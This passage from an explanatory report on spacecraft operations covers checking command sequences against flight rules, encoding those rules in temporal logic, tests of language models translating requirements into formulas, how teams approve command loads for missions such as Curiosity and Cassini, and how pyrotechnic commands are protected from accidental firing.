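All four commands exist and have valid arguments, so the sequence passes the syntax check. A static checker then compares the times of the first two commands and finds that the motor would move after only 10 minutes of heating. The engineer moves the turn to 09:15 and the picture to 09:17.

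The static checker also finds the picture command, but it can't determine whether the mast will still be turning, so a person has to check that rule. The mast is now at 170 degrees. The shortest turn to −100 degrees is 90 degrees, which takes a minute and a half. That seems to leave 30 seconds to spare, and the engineer marks the rule as satisfied.

The mast has a mechanical stop at 180 degrees that blocks the shorter route, so the flight software turns the mast 270 degrees the other way, which takes four and a half minutes. In a simulation with the real flight software, the camera takes its picture at 09:17, but the mast keeps turning until 09:19:30. The engineer moves the picture to 09:20.

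SEQGEN could have found this error too if its model had included the stop. If the model assumed the shortest route, SEQGEN would have repeated the engineer's mistake.

### The state at the start

The simulation revealed the error only because it started with the mast at 170 degrees. If the mast had started at −10 degrees, the turn to −100 would have taken a minute and a half without crossing the stop, and the original timing would have looked fine.

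This is why JPL's Principle 7.1.6 requires teams to base a sequence on the known state of the spacecraft, or to have the sequence establish that state. In the example, the engineer could read the mast's angle from recent data, or start the sequence by turning the mast to a fixed position. The extra turn would take time, but the sequence would work even if the data were out of date.

Perseverance sends home a few hundred kilobytes of compressed data from its parameter memory, and a program called NPM Direct decodes them into several hundred thousand variables. NPM Direct can then convert the variables into a form that SSim can load, even though the computers that run SSim arrange data in memory differently from the rover's computer. For Curiosity, engineers had to infer much of this state with scripts, many of them written by hand, and Verma and colleagues note that such scripts can contain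 errors.

Even a perfect copy of the rover's memory describes only the rover's state when it sent the data. The rest of the old plan may still have to run before the new load takes over, so the team has to predict how that will change the rover's state. An unexpected fault can make the prediction wrong.

Some conditions that affect a drive are not in the rover's memory. A height map, for example, shows the shape of a sandy ripple but not how firmly the sand will hold a wheel. On sol 548, Perseverance set out on a 200-metre drive but stopped after 20 metres, on a ripple it had crossed four months earlier with much less slipping. The rover measured 65.5 per cent slip, and an onboard limit, which the drivers had set at 60 per cent, stopped the drive.

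Models can also give conflicting results. Hazelrig and colleagues said in March 2025 that Perseverance's team was using three power models and still had not reconciled them. A plan could then have enough energy according to one model and too little according to another, and the safe response is to use the more pessimistic one.

### How caution becomes unused time

JPL's Principle 7.1.7 requires operating margins in every activity that a stored sequence controls, because predictions can be wrong. The margins cover power, temperature, communications, memory, timing, and the capacity of the computer and its data connections.

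In the example, an engineer who did not know the mast's starting angle would have to allow for the longest possible turn to −100 degrees. That turn starts right beside the stop at 180 degrees, covers 280 degrees and takes four minutes and 40 seconds, so the engineer would have to schedule the picture for 09:19:40. If the turn took only a minute and a half, the camera would be idle for the remaining three minutes and ten seconds.

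*Command Errors* notes that most commands finish in close to their best-case time, although planners allow for the worst case. Parjan and Gaines report that activities on Curiosity took an average of 28 per cent less time than predicted.

A team cannot simply cut the margin by 28 per cent, because that figure is an average and the margin is there for the days when an activity runs long. If the margin runs out, the rover may cut off an observation or drain the battery further than planned, and the team will see the problem in the next day's data. Unused time is much less noticeable. Better models and fresher data allow smaller margins because they reduce the range of outcomes the team has to cover. The sequence could also trigger the camera as soon as the mast stops, but reviewers would then not know exactly when the camera would operate.

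## Can flight rules be written in temporal logic?

Before software can check a flight rule, someone has to translate it from English into a form a computer can evaluate. *A Flight Rule Checker for the LADEE Lunar Spacecraft* (Kurklu and Havelund, 2020) reports that missions have traditionally done this by writing ordinary programs in languages such as MATLAB or Python. The engineer who understands the rule may not be able to read the program, and the programmer may not understand the spacecraft, so they have to check the program together. The rule can instead be written as a temporal logic formula, which can be about as short as the English and has one exact meaning.

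Temporal logic works well for rules about the order and spacing of commands. Rules that depend on the spacecraft's state also need data or a model to supply that state, and some rules require human decisions that can't be expressed as a formula. Even for rules about order and spacing, much of the work is deciding what the English wording means.

### The operators

Temporal logic starts from simple statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the rover is moving" or "command A goes out now". These combine with "not", "and", "or" and an arrow (→) that means "if ... then". A statement with an arrow is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so "moving → stowed" is true whenever the rover stands still, even if its instruments are not stowed.

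Temporal operators extend such statements to later moments. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, use the standard ones:

- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later moment
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later moment
- X p ("next"): p is true at the next step
- p U q ("until"): q becomes true at some point, and p stays true up to then
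- p W q ("weak until"): the same, except that q may never become true, in which case p has to stay true throughout

Some versions of the logic add time bounds. G≤30 p means that p is true throughout the next 30 seconds, and F≤30 p means that p is true at some moment in that period. One such version, signal temporal logic, can also compare a measured value, such as a temperature, with a limit, such as −20 °C.

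### Three rules as formulas

Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, in *Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*, give the simple rule that all of a rover's instruments must be stowed when it moves. In temporal logic, the rule is G(moving → stowed).

In *Constraint Checking During Error Recovery*, Lutz and Wong quote a rule from the Jupiter probe Galileo under which operators could power on spin detector B only after turning off spin detector A. As a formula, this is (not B-on) W A-off, where W is the weak "until". The strong "until" would require A-off to happen eventually, so a sequence that left detector A running throughout and never touched B would break the rule. The formula also stops applying after the first A-off, so a team that might turn A back on would need to add G(A-on → ((not B-on) W A-off)).

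The third rule is "do not send B within 30 seconds after A", which becomes G(A → G≤30 not B). The English leaves open whether B may go out exactly 30 seconds after A or at the same moment as A. The formula forbids both. An engineer who wants to allow either one has to change the formula, which makes the decision explicit.

### Checking a formula against a list of commands

Here are two lists of commands to test against the 30-second rule.

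| Time | First list | Second list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | A | A |
| 10:00:20 | C | C |
| 10:00:25 | | B |
| 10:00:45 | B | |
| 10:01:30 | A | A |

The outer "always" requires the bracketed part, A → G≤30 not B, to be true at every moment. That part can be false only when A goes out, so only 10:00:00 and 10:01:30 need checking.

In the first list, the 30 seconds after the first A end at 10:00:30 and contain C but not B, so "G≤30 not B" is true at 10:00:00. No commands follow the second A within 30 seconds, so the formula is also true at 10:01:30 and the list passes.

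In the second list, B goes out at 10:00:25, so "G≤30 not B" is false at 10:00:00. A is true at 10:00:00, so the arrow has a true left side and a false right side, and the part in brackets is false. One such moment makes the outer "always" false, so the list fails. A checker can report the two commands responsible, A at 10:00:00 and B at 10:00:25.

The first list passes, but the check covers only the commands in that list. If the next command load sends B at 10:01:50, the spacecraft will break the rule even though each load passes on its own. The checker therefore also needs the last 30 seconds of the previous load.

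### The same rule as a state machine

A state machine is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The one below checks the 30-second rule. It starts in the state "clear" and processes the commands in order.

| State | Command | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | A | Store its time and go to "waiting" |
| Clear | Any other | Stay in "clear" |
| Waiting | B, 30 seconds or less after the stored time | Report an error |
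| Waiting | A | Replace the stored time and stay in "waiting" |
| Waiting | Any other, including a later B | Stay in "waiting" |

The machine needs to store only the time of the latest A, because that A's 30 seconds end last. On the second list, it stores 10:00:00, ignores C, and reports an error at B.

The machine differs from the formula only when A and B have the same time and B comes first in the file. The machine is then still in "clear" when it reaches B, so it misses the violation.

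### TraceContract and the LADEE checker

TraceContract is an extension of the programming language Scala. Engineers use it to write rules as a mixture of state machines and temporal logic, adding ordinary code where they need it. In *Checking Flight Rules with TraceContract*, Barringer, Havelund and colleagues tried it on eight flight rules, written in English, from three NASA lunar missions.

One rule, which has the same form as the 30-second example, forbids commands to the attitude control system within one second of a command that changes that system's mode. Barringer and colleagues checked only the second after the mode change, because the rule is meant to let the system settle in its new mode. The wording could also include the second before.

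Two other translations slightly changed the meaning of the rules. One rule required an amplifier to be on for 300 seconds before operators turned on a modulator, because the amplifier takes 300 seconds to warm up. The published code rejects a gap of exactly 300 seconds, which the English version allows. Another rule required the spacecraft to "acquire and maintain" an orientation toward the Sun within 30 minutes. The code stops checking as soon as the spacecraft reports that it is pointing at the Sun, so it doesn't check that the spacecraft maintains that orientation.

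Barringer and colleagues also printed a MATLAB program for a rule against firing the main thrusters in a certain mode. It takes about 40 lines, and the TraceContract version takes 11. They concede that the comparison is not quite fair, since much of the MATLAB code only counts and prints errors. But the MATLAB program also has to step through the list of commands itself, and as printed it stops before the last one, so it would miss a forbidden thruster firing at the very end.

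After this trial, NASA chose TraceContract for LADEE, a spacecraft that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust for seven months from September 2013. Each day's sequence contained tens to hundreds of commands. Kurklu translated the English rules by hand. She programmed 37, and the mission actively used 31. An operator selected the rules to run, entered the spacecraft's expected state, and received a report of any violations.

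Kurklu and Havelund describe six of the rules in general terms. Three concern timing:

- no more than a set number of commands may go out in one second
- a device must receive its activation command within a set period after its power comes on
- one feature must not become active while another is shutting down

The code for the last of these looks for the two commands in either order, so it also detects them when they have the same time. The other three rules check a time stamp, a change of value in a certain mode, and a mathematical function of a command's arguments.

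TraceContract can evaluate temporal logic formulas directly, but the LADEE checker's rules were all written as state machines and program code. The activation rule, for instance, relied on a long handwritten table that matched each device's power command with its activation command, which is easy to include in a program but awkward to express in a formula. However, other software cannot easily analyse rules written this way, for example to find two that contradict each other.

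Kurklu and Havelund found it hard to work out which command parameters the English rules referred to and to express the rules in TraceContract, but programming mistakes were not a problem. If a rule checks for the wrong parameter name, it may never find a violation, and its clean reports will look the same as those of a correct rule.

The best evidence that the checker was useful comes from the person responsible for LADEE's command sequences, who said it found errors "perhaps every other command sequencing cycle". This estimate is from memory and doesn't indicate how serious the errors were, but if it is even roughly right, the checker's 31 rules caught errors often.

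### Branches and model checking

LADEE's sequences had no loops or branches, so each could produce only one list of commands, which computer scientists call a trace. Checking this one trace therefore checks every command the sequence could send.

A branch creates a second possible trace, and ten independent branches in a row create 1,024 possible traces. For example, a spacecraft might send A and then measure a motor's temperature. It waits 40 seconds before sending B if the motor is cold, but sends B immediately if the motor is warm. A simulation with a cold motor obeys the 30-second rule, so the engineer may never see the trace that breaks it.

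Model checking explores every path through a model of the system. If a path violates the formula, the software reports it. But the result depends on how accurate the model is, and the number of states can grow too large to explore.

Stone, Carter and colleagues (2012) at JPL designed a single language for command sequences, spacecraft models and flight rules, described in *Improved modeling and validation of command sequences using a checkable sequence language*. They used model checking to supplement or replace simulation so that they could cover more of the possible paths, and they tried the language on real mission rules and models. Using a single language also removes a translation step that could introduce inconsistencies between a rule and the model.

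Processes that run in parallel cause similar trouble, even if none of them branches. Galileo had to continue its most important sequences while its error-recovery software responded to a fault, and that software could start at any time. One constraint required operators to power on the S-band and X-band transmitters either less than 30 seconds or more than six minutes apart. Suppose a sequence turns on the S-band transmitter at 10:00:00, and a recovery program turns on the X-band transmitter 20 seconds after it starts. The recovery program can safely start in the first 10 seconds after 10:00:00 or at any time after 10:05:40, but not in the five and a half minutes between.

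Lutz and Wong wrote a program that calculates such safe start times, so it doesn't have to simulate every combination. They ran it on 40 constraints for Galileo's arrival at Jupiter, using an early version of the code, and it flagged seven. At least one was a false alarm, because the required command had gone out six hours earlier. Lutz and Wong also found eight errors in the documentation while they were still formalising the constraints for the program.

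Raimondi and colleagues used flight rules to test a planner and its model of the spacecraft. They wrote each rule as a formula, derived test cases from it and turned these into goals for the planner. For the rule about stowed instruments, one test asks for a plan in which the rover moves with its instruments out. If the planner finds such a plan, the model allows a violation; otherwise, the model passes that test. On a small example rover, the planner took about ten minutes to stop searching without finding a forbidden plan, but less than 30 seconds to find a permitted one.

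Most of the flight rules in the study fitted known patterns. The study's method could not handle one temporal operator inside another, but none of the rules in the study had this structure. The 30-second rule has one "always" inside another, so rules about spacing between commands may need a different method.

### What resists formalisation

Vague wording is the most common obstacle. Etumi and colleagues collected 116 requirements for space robots from published sources and found that many were ambiguous. The requirements often omitted timing, so they had to infer it from their understanding of the mission. Even careful people make mistakes when translating requirements into logic. One of their aviation examples requires that "at least one side" of a cockpit be the pilot flying side, but the formal version limits a variable called PilotFlying to one or less, which means "at most one side"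 if the variable counts sides.

Some rules depend on conditions that a command list does not contain. One of the eight lunar-mission rules forbids powering on an instrument while any temperature sensor reads below −20 °C. The formula is easy to write, but the readings are not available before uplink, so the team has to predict them. Alternatively, the team can run the checker during operations. Peters and Ramanna (1992), in *Verifying command sequences for satellite systems*, designed a checker in a timed version of the logic and illustrated it with the ocean-observing satellite TOPEX/Poseidon. The checker took the satellite's telemetry as input and responded to a violation by selecting a prepared recovery schedule. If no sensor measures the condition, neither approach can supply a value for the formula.

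Other rules need a model of what the commands do. Barringer and colleagues left out the rule that an instrument must never point at the Sun, because a list of commands doesn't show where the instrument will point. They suggest using a simulator for such rules. *Automated Constraint Checking of Spacecraft Command Sequences* (Horvath, Alkalaj and colleagues, 1994) had already defined a system in which operations staff could write both the models and the rules.

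Plain temporal logic also cannot express some rules. When Etumi and colleagues asked five experts about their patterns, several pointed out that a robot might reasonably enter a forbidden zone briefly before returning to safety. A rule that allows this needs time bounds, which plain temporal logic lacks. It also has no way to refer to "every robot", which is needed for a rule that every robot in a swarm must stay in contact with every other.

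Judgment is the hardest part of a flight rule to replace with a formula. For a rule like the shuttle's "best effort" docking, a formula could at most confirm that a sensor had failed and that someone had recorded a decision.

### FRET and automatic translation

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, lets engineers write rules in a restricted form of English called FRETISH and generates temporal logic formulas from them. Each sentence has a fixed set of fields. The rule about stowed instruments could read "Whenever moving the Rover shall immediately satisfy stowed". With "upon" in place of "whenever", the rule would apply only at the moment the rover starts to move, so it would allow the instruments to come out halfway through the drive. Etumi and colleagues found that having to choose between the two words made them notice such differences.

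FRET can pass its results to other software, including the model checker NuSMV and tools that monitor a running system, according to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026). *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes FRET's output as a logic with time bounds, but Etumi and colleagues report that the current version cannot express real-time requirements. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that engineers still have to rewrite the original English into FRETISH by hand, and that some have needed extra variables for conditions FRETISH cannot express directly.

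Several groups have tried to automate the translation with language models. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. When asked directly for a formula, the model was correct 43.8 per cent of the time. It found nearly all the basic conditions but often combined them wrongly. For example, it treated "unless" as "not" where the requirement meant "until". Accuracy rose to 88.4 per cent when the model first broke each requirement into a tree of conditions and a fixed program turned the tree into a formula. Experts corrected the remaining 13 formulas within ten minutes. Several of the errors came from the requirements themselves, such as one that called for action "as soon as possible".

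The text of a requirement may also leave out part of its meaning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, give the example of a spacecraft that must rotate slower than 0.15 degrees per second on every axis for 44.8 seconds. The flight software represents this condition with a single variable, dwCount, and only the interface tables and the engineers' knowledge connect the two. A system that used such tables reached 85 per cent precision and 88 per cent recall on 79 spacecraft control requirements. The paper contradicts itself on this condition, giving dwCount as above 44.8 seconds in the text and as 44.8 seconds or less in an example.

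Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements of varying difficulty to write as formulas, without any special training or tools. The share of correct formulas on the first try ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. The models averaged only 17 per cent on one short requirement, which allowed a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong answer was "if neither condition holds, the override is allowed". This formula never forbids the override, because when one of the conditions does hold, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole formula true whether or not the override is allowed.

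Better models alone may not make translation into temporal logic reliable enough. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) tested models on 500 requirements with time bounds and numerical limits. The strongest levelled off at about 89 per cent accuracy, and a newer generation did no better. They argue that no translator can recover information that the author of a requirement never wrote down. Their system translates each formula back into English so that the user can accept or correct it. For example, one model turned "the blind must remain closed for the next 5 minutes" into a formula with "eventually". The back-translation read "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", so the error was easy to see without reading the formula. With this feedback, the strongest models reached 98.0 to 99.2 per cent.

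None of these tests used a mission's flight rules, so the figures are only a rough guide. About 740 of Perseverance's rules had no software check when the rover landed. Translating them all would produce around 80 wrong formulas at 89 per cent accuracy, and between 6 and 15 at 98 to 99.2 per cent. Someone would still have to find the wrong ones. Operators will soon notice and investigate a formula that rejects good command loads, but one that accepts bad loads raises no alarm, so the team has to test every formula on at least one list of commands that breaks the rule.

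## Who approves a command load before it is sent?

A command load that passes every software check still needs people to approve it. A Mars rover's team approves the load in stages during the planning shift. Scientists and engineers first agree on what the rover should do, then on the main sequences for doing it, and finally on sending the finished load. By then the load may be too long for any one person to have read in full, so the final approval depends heavily on checks that different people made earlier in the day.

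### A planning day on Curiosity

Curiosity's team organised its planning shift around six meetings, which Gaines and colleagues describe in order. The rover planners in the table are the engineers who plan driving and arm movements.

| Meeting | Who takes part | What they review | What they decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tactical Activity Coordination Tagup | Scientists, engineers and rover planners | A first assessment of the rover's health and a preview of the science | What limits the day's plan, and what the scientists need from the rover planners |
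| Science Operations Working Group | Scientists, instrument specialists and engineering leads | The combined activity plan and its predicted use of time, energy and data | Which activities to keep |
| Activity Plan Approval Meeting | Science and engineering teams | Changes to the plan and a final resource check | Whether to start writing sequences |
| Master/Submaster Walkthrough | Science and engineering teams | The master sequence, submasters and rover planners' sequences | Whether the activities fit together |
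| Sequence Report Walkthrough | Science and engineering teams | The combined load, with simulation and flight-rule results | The disposition of each flight-rule issue |
| Command Approval Meeting | Science and engineering teams | Final checks and the transmission schedule | Whether to send the load |

JPL's *Science Operations*, written before Curiosity landed, describes the individual roles. The chair of the science group leads the scientists to agreement and decides if they cannot agree. A documentarian records why they preferred one observation to another. The Mission Manager reports on the rover's condition, and the Tactical Uplink Lead takes the group through the skeleton plan.

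Each instrument has a Payload Uplink Lead, who writes and validates its sequences. The chair must verify that these leads have validated every sequence, but can do so without reading the sequences. The Master/Submaster Walkthrough does not cover every sequence.

Gaines and colleagues say that "the team" gives final approval at the Command Approval Meeting, and do not name a specific official. Hayden and Tumer report that the operations team manager approves the sequence for landings and other critical events.

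*My first day roving on Mars*, a team member's account of a shift, describes a team considering whether to drive over a rock. A scientist on the phone asked whether they could just put the arm up, and the Tactical Uplink Lead refused because it was too risky. The team decided to stop at the rock and take more pictures. At the final walk-through, people around the room called out "check!" to confirm that the plan represented their part correctly.

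### Twenty-two weeks for Cassini

The team that operated Cassini, NASA's Saturn orbiter, took 22 weeks to turn an agreed science plan into a sequence ready to fly. Steadman and Ray (2011), in *A Year in the Life of the Cassini-Huygens Mission*, divide this work into five stages:

- In Port 1, the team settled where the spacecraft would point.
- In Port 2, it added observations that could share another instrument's pointing, checked data volumes, and began negotiating for antenna time on Earth.
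- In Port 3, it assembled the full sequence and estimated how much thruster fuel it would use.
- In the stage called PSIV, it approved waivers and finished the antenna negotiations.
- In the last stage, FSIV, it corrected only problems that threatened the spacecraft's health and safety.

The team checked the flight rules in each of the first four stages. A Cassini engineer who found a violation in Port 1 had months to deal with it, compared with perhaps an hour or two for a Curiosity engineer who found one late in the shift. Restricting the last stage to health and safety also kept people from making late improvements to the science, which could have introduced new errors.

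One of the sequences lasted about ten weeks. At that length, the team would have had two or three in preparation at any time while another ran on the spacecraft. Twelve instrument teams in different time zones contributed commands, so the work was not leisurely even with 22 weeks to prepare.

### From weeks to hours

Mishkin, Lee and colleagues explain in *Integrated Human-Robotic Missions to the Moon and Mars* why deep-space missions traditionally spent weeks or more on a command load. A load could contain tens of thousands of commands and control the spacecraft for months, and one command that switched off a key device could end the mission. An orbiter's commands also stay valid longer than a rover's.

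| Mission and period | Preparation time | Period covered by the load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cassini, 2010 | 22 weeks | About 10 weeks in one case |
| Spirit and Opportunity, early 2004 | About 18 hours, in three shifts | One sol |
| Spirit and Opportunity, 2009 | Up to 10 hours | One to three sols |
| Curiosity, 2012 | 16 hours, in two shifts | One sol |
| Curiosity, autumn 2014 | 10 hours, in one shift | One or more sols |
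| Curiosity, spring 2015 | 9.5 hours, in one shift | One or more sols |

Before Curiosity landed, JPL aimed to cut the process to eight hours or less during the first 90 days or so, but it had not done so by the spring of 2015. Perseverance's process averaged less than six hours in March 2025, after an onboard planner had taken over the scheduling.

Automation and simpler planning saved a lot of time on Spirit and Opportunity. According to Barrett and colleagues, planning the activities for a single sol initially took up to four hours. The team then introduced a spreadsheet that produced a rough plan in less than 15 minutes, after which detailed planning for as many as three sols often took under 45 minutes. Scripts also generated the master sequence and submasters from the schedule and combined all the sequences into one set.

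Mission teams moved other work to an earlier day. Curiosity's scientists began discussing Tuesday's skeleton plan on Monday, although they could lose this work if the new data changed the plan. On Perseverance, one group plans the next few sols while another writes the commands for the current one.

Curiosity's managers also planned to merge meetings and roles when the team went from two shifts to one. The scientists' kickoff meeting became part of the working group meeting. With two shifts, a Science Uplink Representative took over from the science chair partway through and verified that the instrument specialists had validated their sequences. With one shift, the chair did both jobs. This removed a handover that could go wrong, but it also removed someone who came to the plan fresh. The team kept the flight-rule checks and the final approval meeting.

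### New, reused and urgent commands

People check newly written sequences most closely. In 2009, the Spirit and Opportunity teams still inspected each one in detail. When they reused an archived observation, they mainly had to decide whether it suited the new target, lighting and time of day.

A team can also approve commands long before it needs them. *Sol 1 Update on Curiosity from USGS Scientist Ken Herkenhoff* reports that the commands for the rover's first days on Mars were on board before it landed. The team had tested this phase in detail, so unless something unexpected happened, planners mainly had to model the activities and confirm them. Mishkin and colleagues explain that controllers of NASA's crewed missions used commands validated before the flight, and that a formal review of the shuttle's procedures, timelines and flight rules took place three to four months before each mission.

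*Command Errors* points out that reusable sequences cannot contain fixed dates and times, so software on the ground or on the spacecraft has to work out the timing for each use. Reviewers who approve a reusable sequence therefore cannot know everything else that will be happening when it runs.

Real-time commands raise a similar problem, because the spacecraft may already be running a stored sequence. On Cassini, the engineers who led each sequence also built any real-time commands it needed. According to NASA, they checked the sequence and the real-time commands together against the flight rules, because a command that is safe on its own may conflict with one already on board.

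Cassini's engine burns had their own approval process. The team reserved time for them in the main sequence, but wrote most of the commands only days or hours before the burn. Navigators designed the burn, and spacecraft engineers built the commands and checked them against the flight rules. Another engineer verified the spacecraft's health before sending the commands. The team also reserved a backup communication session in case it could not use the first.

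In an emergency, engineers may have to send commands before they understand what went wrong. Steadman and Ray describe how engineers lost contact with Cassini on 2 November 2010 while loading software onto a backup computer. The team called a meeting, and about an hour after the loss the signal returned, with the spacecraft in safe mode. The engineers first determined its condition and sent the commands that its systems and instruments needed immediately. They then retrieved recorded data to find the cause.

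The team carried out a course correction on 8 November because Cassini needed it to stay on its planned route. They did not restart the interrupted science sequence, but waited for the next one to begin. Safe mode had given them time, so they had to decide quickly only on the urgent commands.

Barrett and colleagues note that a team can formally waive a flight rule if the spacecraft is already in danger and breaking the rule would reduce the risk.

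### When an approved file has to change

A team may have to change an approved file because the spacecraft's predicted state has changed, someone has noticed a new risk, or the scientists want something different. According to *Command Errors*, the team can either replace the file and repeat every check, or skip some checks if the change is small enough. Even if the team repeats every check, a list of the differences helps reviewers decide where to look.

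A small change to the text can have a large effect on the spacecraft. For example, the invented camera mast from the section on simulators turns at one degree per second and cannot pass 180 degrees. If it starts at 170 degrees, a turn to 175 takes five seconds. Adding a minus sign sends it 345 degrees the other way to −175, which takes five minutes and 45 seconds. The author should therefore write the file so that likely changes affect only a few places and reviewers can easily confirm that the rest still works.

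If the Spirit and Opportunity team edited a sequence to fix a flight-rule violation, it ran the final simulation again. Each Perseverance plan goes to the rover as one complete bundle of sequences at the end of the planning day (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024, *Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process*), so a late change to one file can delay the whole bundle.

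### When nobody can approve the next step

Some operations happen too quickly for the spacecraft to wait for approval. Under Principle 7.1.3 of JPL's Design Principles, the success of a time-critical operation must not depend on further commands from Earth once the operation has begun. A team preparing a landing, for example, has to finish its review beforehand and include responses to any faults that operators would otherwise handle.

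The principle allows people to intervene, and JPL recommends that no single failure on the ground should prevent a team from sending commands during a critical event. The principle also allows ground in the loop for routine work, such as a rover waiting overnight for its next plan.

Under a note to the principle, a spacecraft returning to Earth must not begin its landing sequence without a "go" command, while one landing anywhere else begins unless it has received a "no-go". A radio link that broke before a decision arrived would therefore stop a landing on Earth but not one on Mars. The likely reason is that a faulty return could endanger people on Earth, whereas a spacecraft that reaches Mars and does nothing will probably be lost.

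The European Space Agency's Huygens probe, which Cassini carried to Saturn, required this kind of approval. Nobody could send Huygens commands after its release toward the moon Titan. PBS's *Triumph at Saturn Part II* shows the mission's leaders meeting two days before Christmas 2004 for a go/no-go decision on the release. They heard brief reports and then made a single decision, whereas a Cassini sequence went through a 22-week review in which people could still correct a mistake at the next stage.

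### What does an approval certify?

An approval could mean that the approver has read every command, trusts the checks, or accepts the risk. The size of the load limits how much of it the approver can read. Verma and colleagues report that Perseverance executed 20,764 arm and sampling commands in its first 210 sols, about 99 per sol. At ten seconds per command, a person could read 99 commands in about 17 minutes. A 2,000-line sequence would take about five and a half hours, and a load of 20,000 commands would take about 56 hours.

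The person who wrote or inspected a sequence can vouch for its contents, but someone who approves the combined load has to rely on that person's work, the simulator and the constraint checker.

The team accepts a risk most clearly when it grants a waiver, because the request states what could go wrong. An ordinary approval also accepts some risk, including the risk of errors that nobody has thought of. The final approval of a Curiosity load is therefore best understood as confirming that the required checks are finished, that nobody has an unresolved objection, and that the team is willing to send the load. It does not mean that everyone present has checked the commands.

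Group approval gives many specialists a chance to object, which helps when no single person understands every instrument. But if each person calls "check!" only for their own part, a conflict between two parts can go unnoticed unless it shows up in the simulation or the Master/Submaster Walkthrough. A single signer would have a clearer duty to consider the whole load, but would know less about most of it than the specialists do.

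### Fresh eyes and tired ones

JPL requires a second person to verify every operation and measurement when flight hardware is assembled and tested. On Spirit and Opportunity, commands got a similar check at shift changes. *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication* (Parke and Mishkin, 2005) describes an hour-long meeting at which the outgoing team explained the validated plan and both teams reviewed it. The incoming team, which had not prepared the plan, thus checked it shortly before transmission.

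Handovers also cause errors, because the new shift may misunderstand what the old one intended. Parke and Mishkin cite a study of American air traffic control in which a quarter of operational errors occurred within 15 minutes of a handover. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the controllers worked between handovers. If they handed over every hour, a quarter of the errors would fall in those 15 minutes by chance. Parke and Mishkin cite similar findings from other industries, but no error counts from the rovers.

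They recommend handing over in person, with written notes, and explaining the purpose of the work as well as what has been done. A reviewer who knows which rock the scientists want to photograph can notice if the commands would point the camera at a different one.

Perseverance's sampling team reduces handovers by keeping the same operator on an activity for three days. The operator plans it on the first day, writes the commands on the second and evaluates the results on the third. The operator then joins the colleague who is writing the next commands, which helps if the activity has failed and the team has to plan it again. However, an operator who misunderstood something while planning may repeat the mistake when writing the commands, so someone else still needs to check them.

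Fatigue is a particular problem for the last review, which comes at the end of the shift. Staff on the Spirit and Opportunity missions initially started work about 40 minutes later each day to match Martian time, a schedule that Barrett and colleagues describe as unsustainable for a longer mission. In *My first day roving on Mars*, the final walk-through came at the end of a shift that finished two hours late.

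Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, observed Perseverance's operations team over five sols, about two years into the mission. They classified 585 exchanges and behaviours involving about 45 people. Of these, 39 per cent, the largest group, were efforts to reach a decision on time, such as narrowing the options or reminding people of a deadline. These efforts were especially common close to a deadline.

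That group also includes asking colleagues to confirm that they had made a change correctly, so the percentage does not show whether people checked more carefully near a deadline or just hurried. Chan and colleagues did not measure how many errors the team caught, but they found that people disagreed openly, which matters when approval depends on someone being willing to object.

Approval by habit is harder to observe, because careful and careless reviewers both approve a correct load. The false warnings about Curiosity's flight software show how the habit can form. A team could measure the problem by planting known errors in practice loads and counting how many its reviewers find early in a shift and at the end.

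## How are hazardous commands protected from being sent or executed by mistake?

Reviewers will sometimes approve a load that contains a wrong command. The mission usually loses only an observation or a day's driving. But a few commands can end a mission or injure someone on the ground, so engineers protect these with barriers that work even if every reviewer misses the mistake.

### What makes a command hazardous

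NASA's *Hazardous Commands* defines a command as hazardous if running it, including when it runs accidentally, out of order or incorrectly, could lead to a critical or catastrophic hazard identified in the project's hazard analysis. The definition also includes commands that weaken the control of such a hazard, for example by removing an inhibit, which is a physical or software barrier that blocks a hazardous function. A command that only unlocks a firing circuit is therefore hazardous, even though it doesn't fire anything.

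ECSS, through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards, uses the term "critical telecommand" instead. *Space segment operability* (ECSS, 2025) defines this as a telecommand that activates a mission-critical function, which is one that can permanently degrade the mission if it runs wrongly or at the wrong time. Degradation is permanent if neither the main equipment nor any backup can do the job for the rest of the mission. The definition covers harm to the mission rather than to people, and it does not mention commands that only remove an inhibit. The previous edition (ECSS, 2008) also had a category of "vital" functions, which could cause permanent harm by failing to run when needed.

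JPL's Design Principles refer to hazardous activities on the ground and to mission-critical events in flight, such as landings, which must succeed. Hayden and Tumer found in 2005 that engineers at NASA's Goddard and Johnson centres generally used "critical event" to mean an anomaly or a hazardous condition. The two meanings of "critical" call for opposite precautions, either to ensure that an event happens or to prevent it. A landing parachute needs both, because it must open at the right moment and at no other time.

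The standard example of a hazardous command is one that fires a pyrotechnic device, a small explosive charge that cuts a bolt or opens a valve. Opening a propellant valve or firing a thruster during ground work can injure people. Turning off the radio receiver can leave the spacecraft unable to receive the command to turn it back on, and overwriting flight software can disable the computer. JPL gives the example of a command that starts the landing software while the spacecraft is still on its way to Mars.

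### From launch pad to firing

Take an invented spacecraft whose antenna is held down by a bolt. A pyrotechnic device has to cut the bolt after launch. JPL describes four functions in series that prevent accidental firing, called inhibit, arm, enable and fire. Current reaches the device only when all four allow it. On this spacecraft, the release works as follows:

1. During ground work, an open switch in the circuit acts as the inhibit.
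2. At the launch pad, technicians arm the circuit by inserting a plug. The open switch still blocks the current.
3. When the spacecraft separates from the rocket, the separation closes the switch.
4. Shortly before the release, the spacecraft receives or runs the enable command, which closes a second switch.
5. The fire command closes a third switch and sends current to the device.
6. A timer cuts off the current after 10 to 20 milliseconds, whether or not the bolt has broken.
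7. A disable command opens the second switch again.

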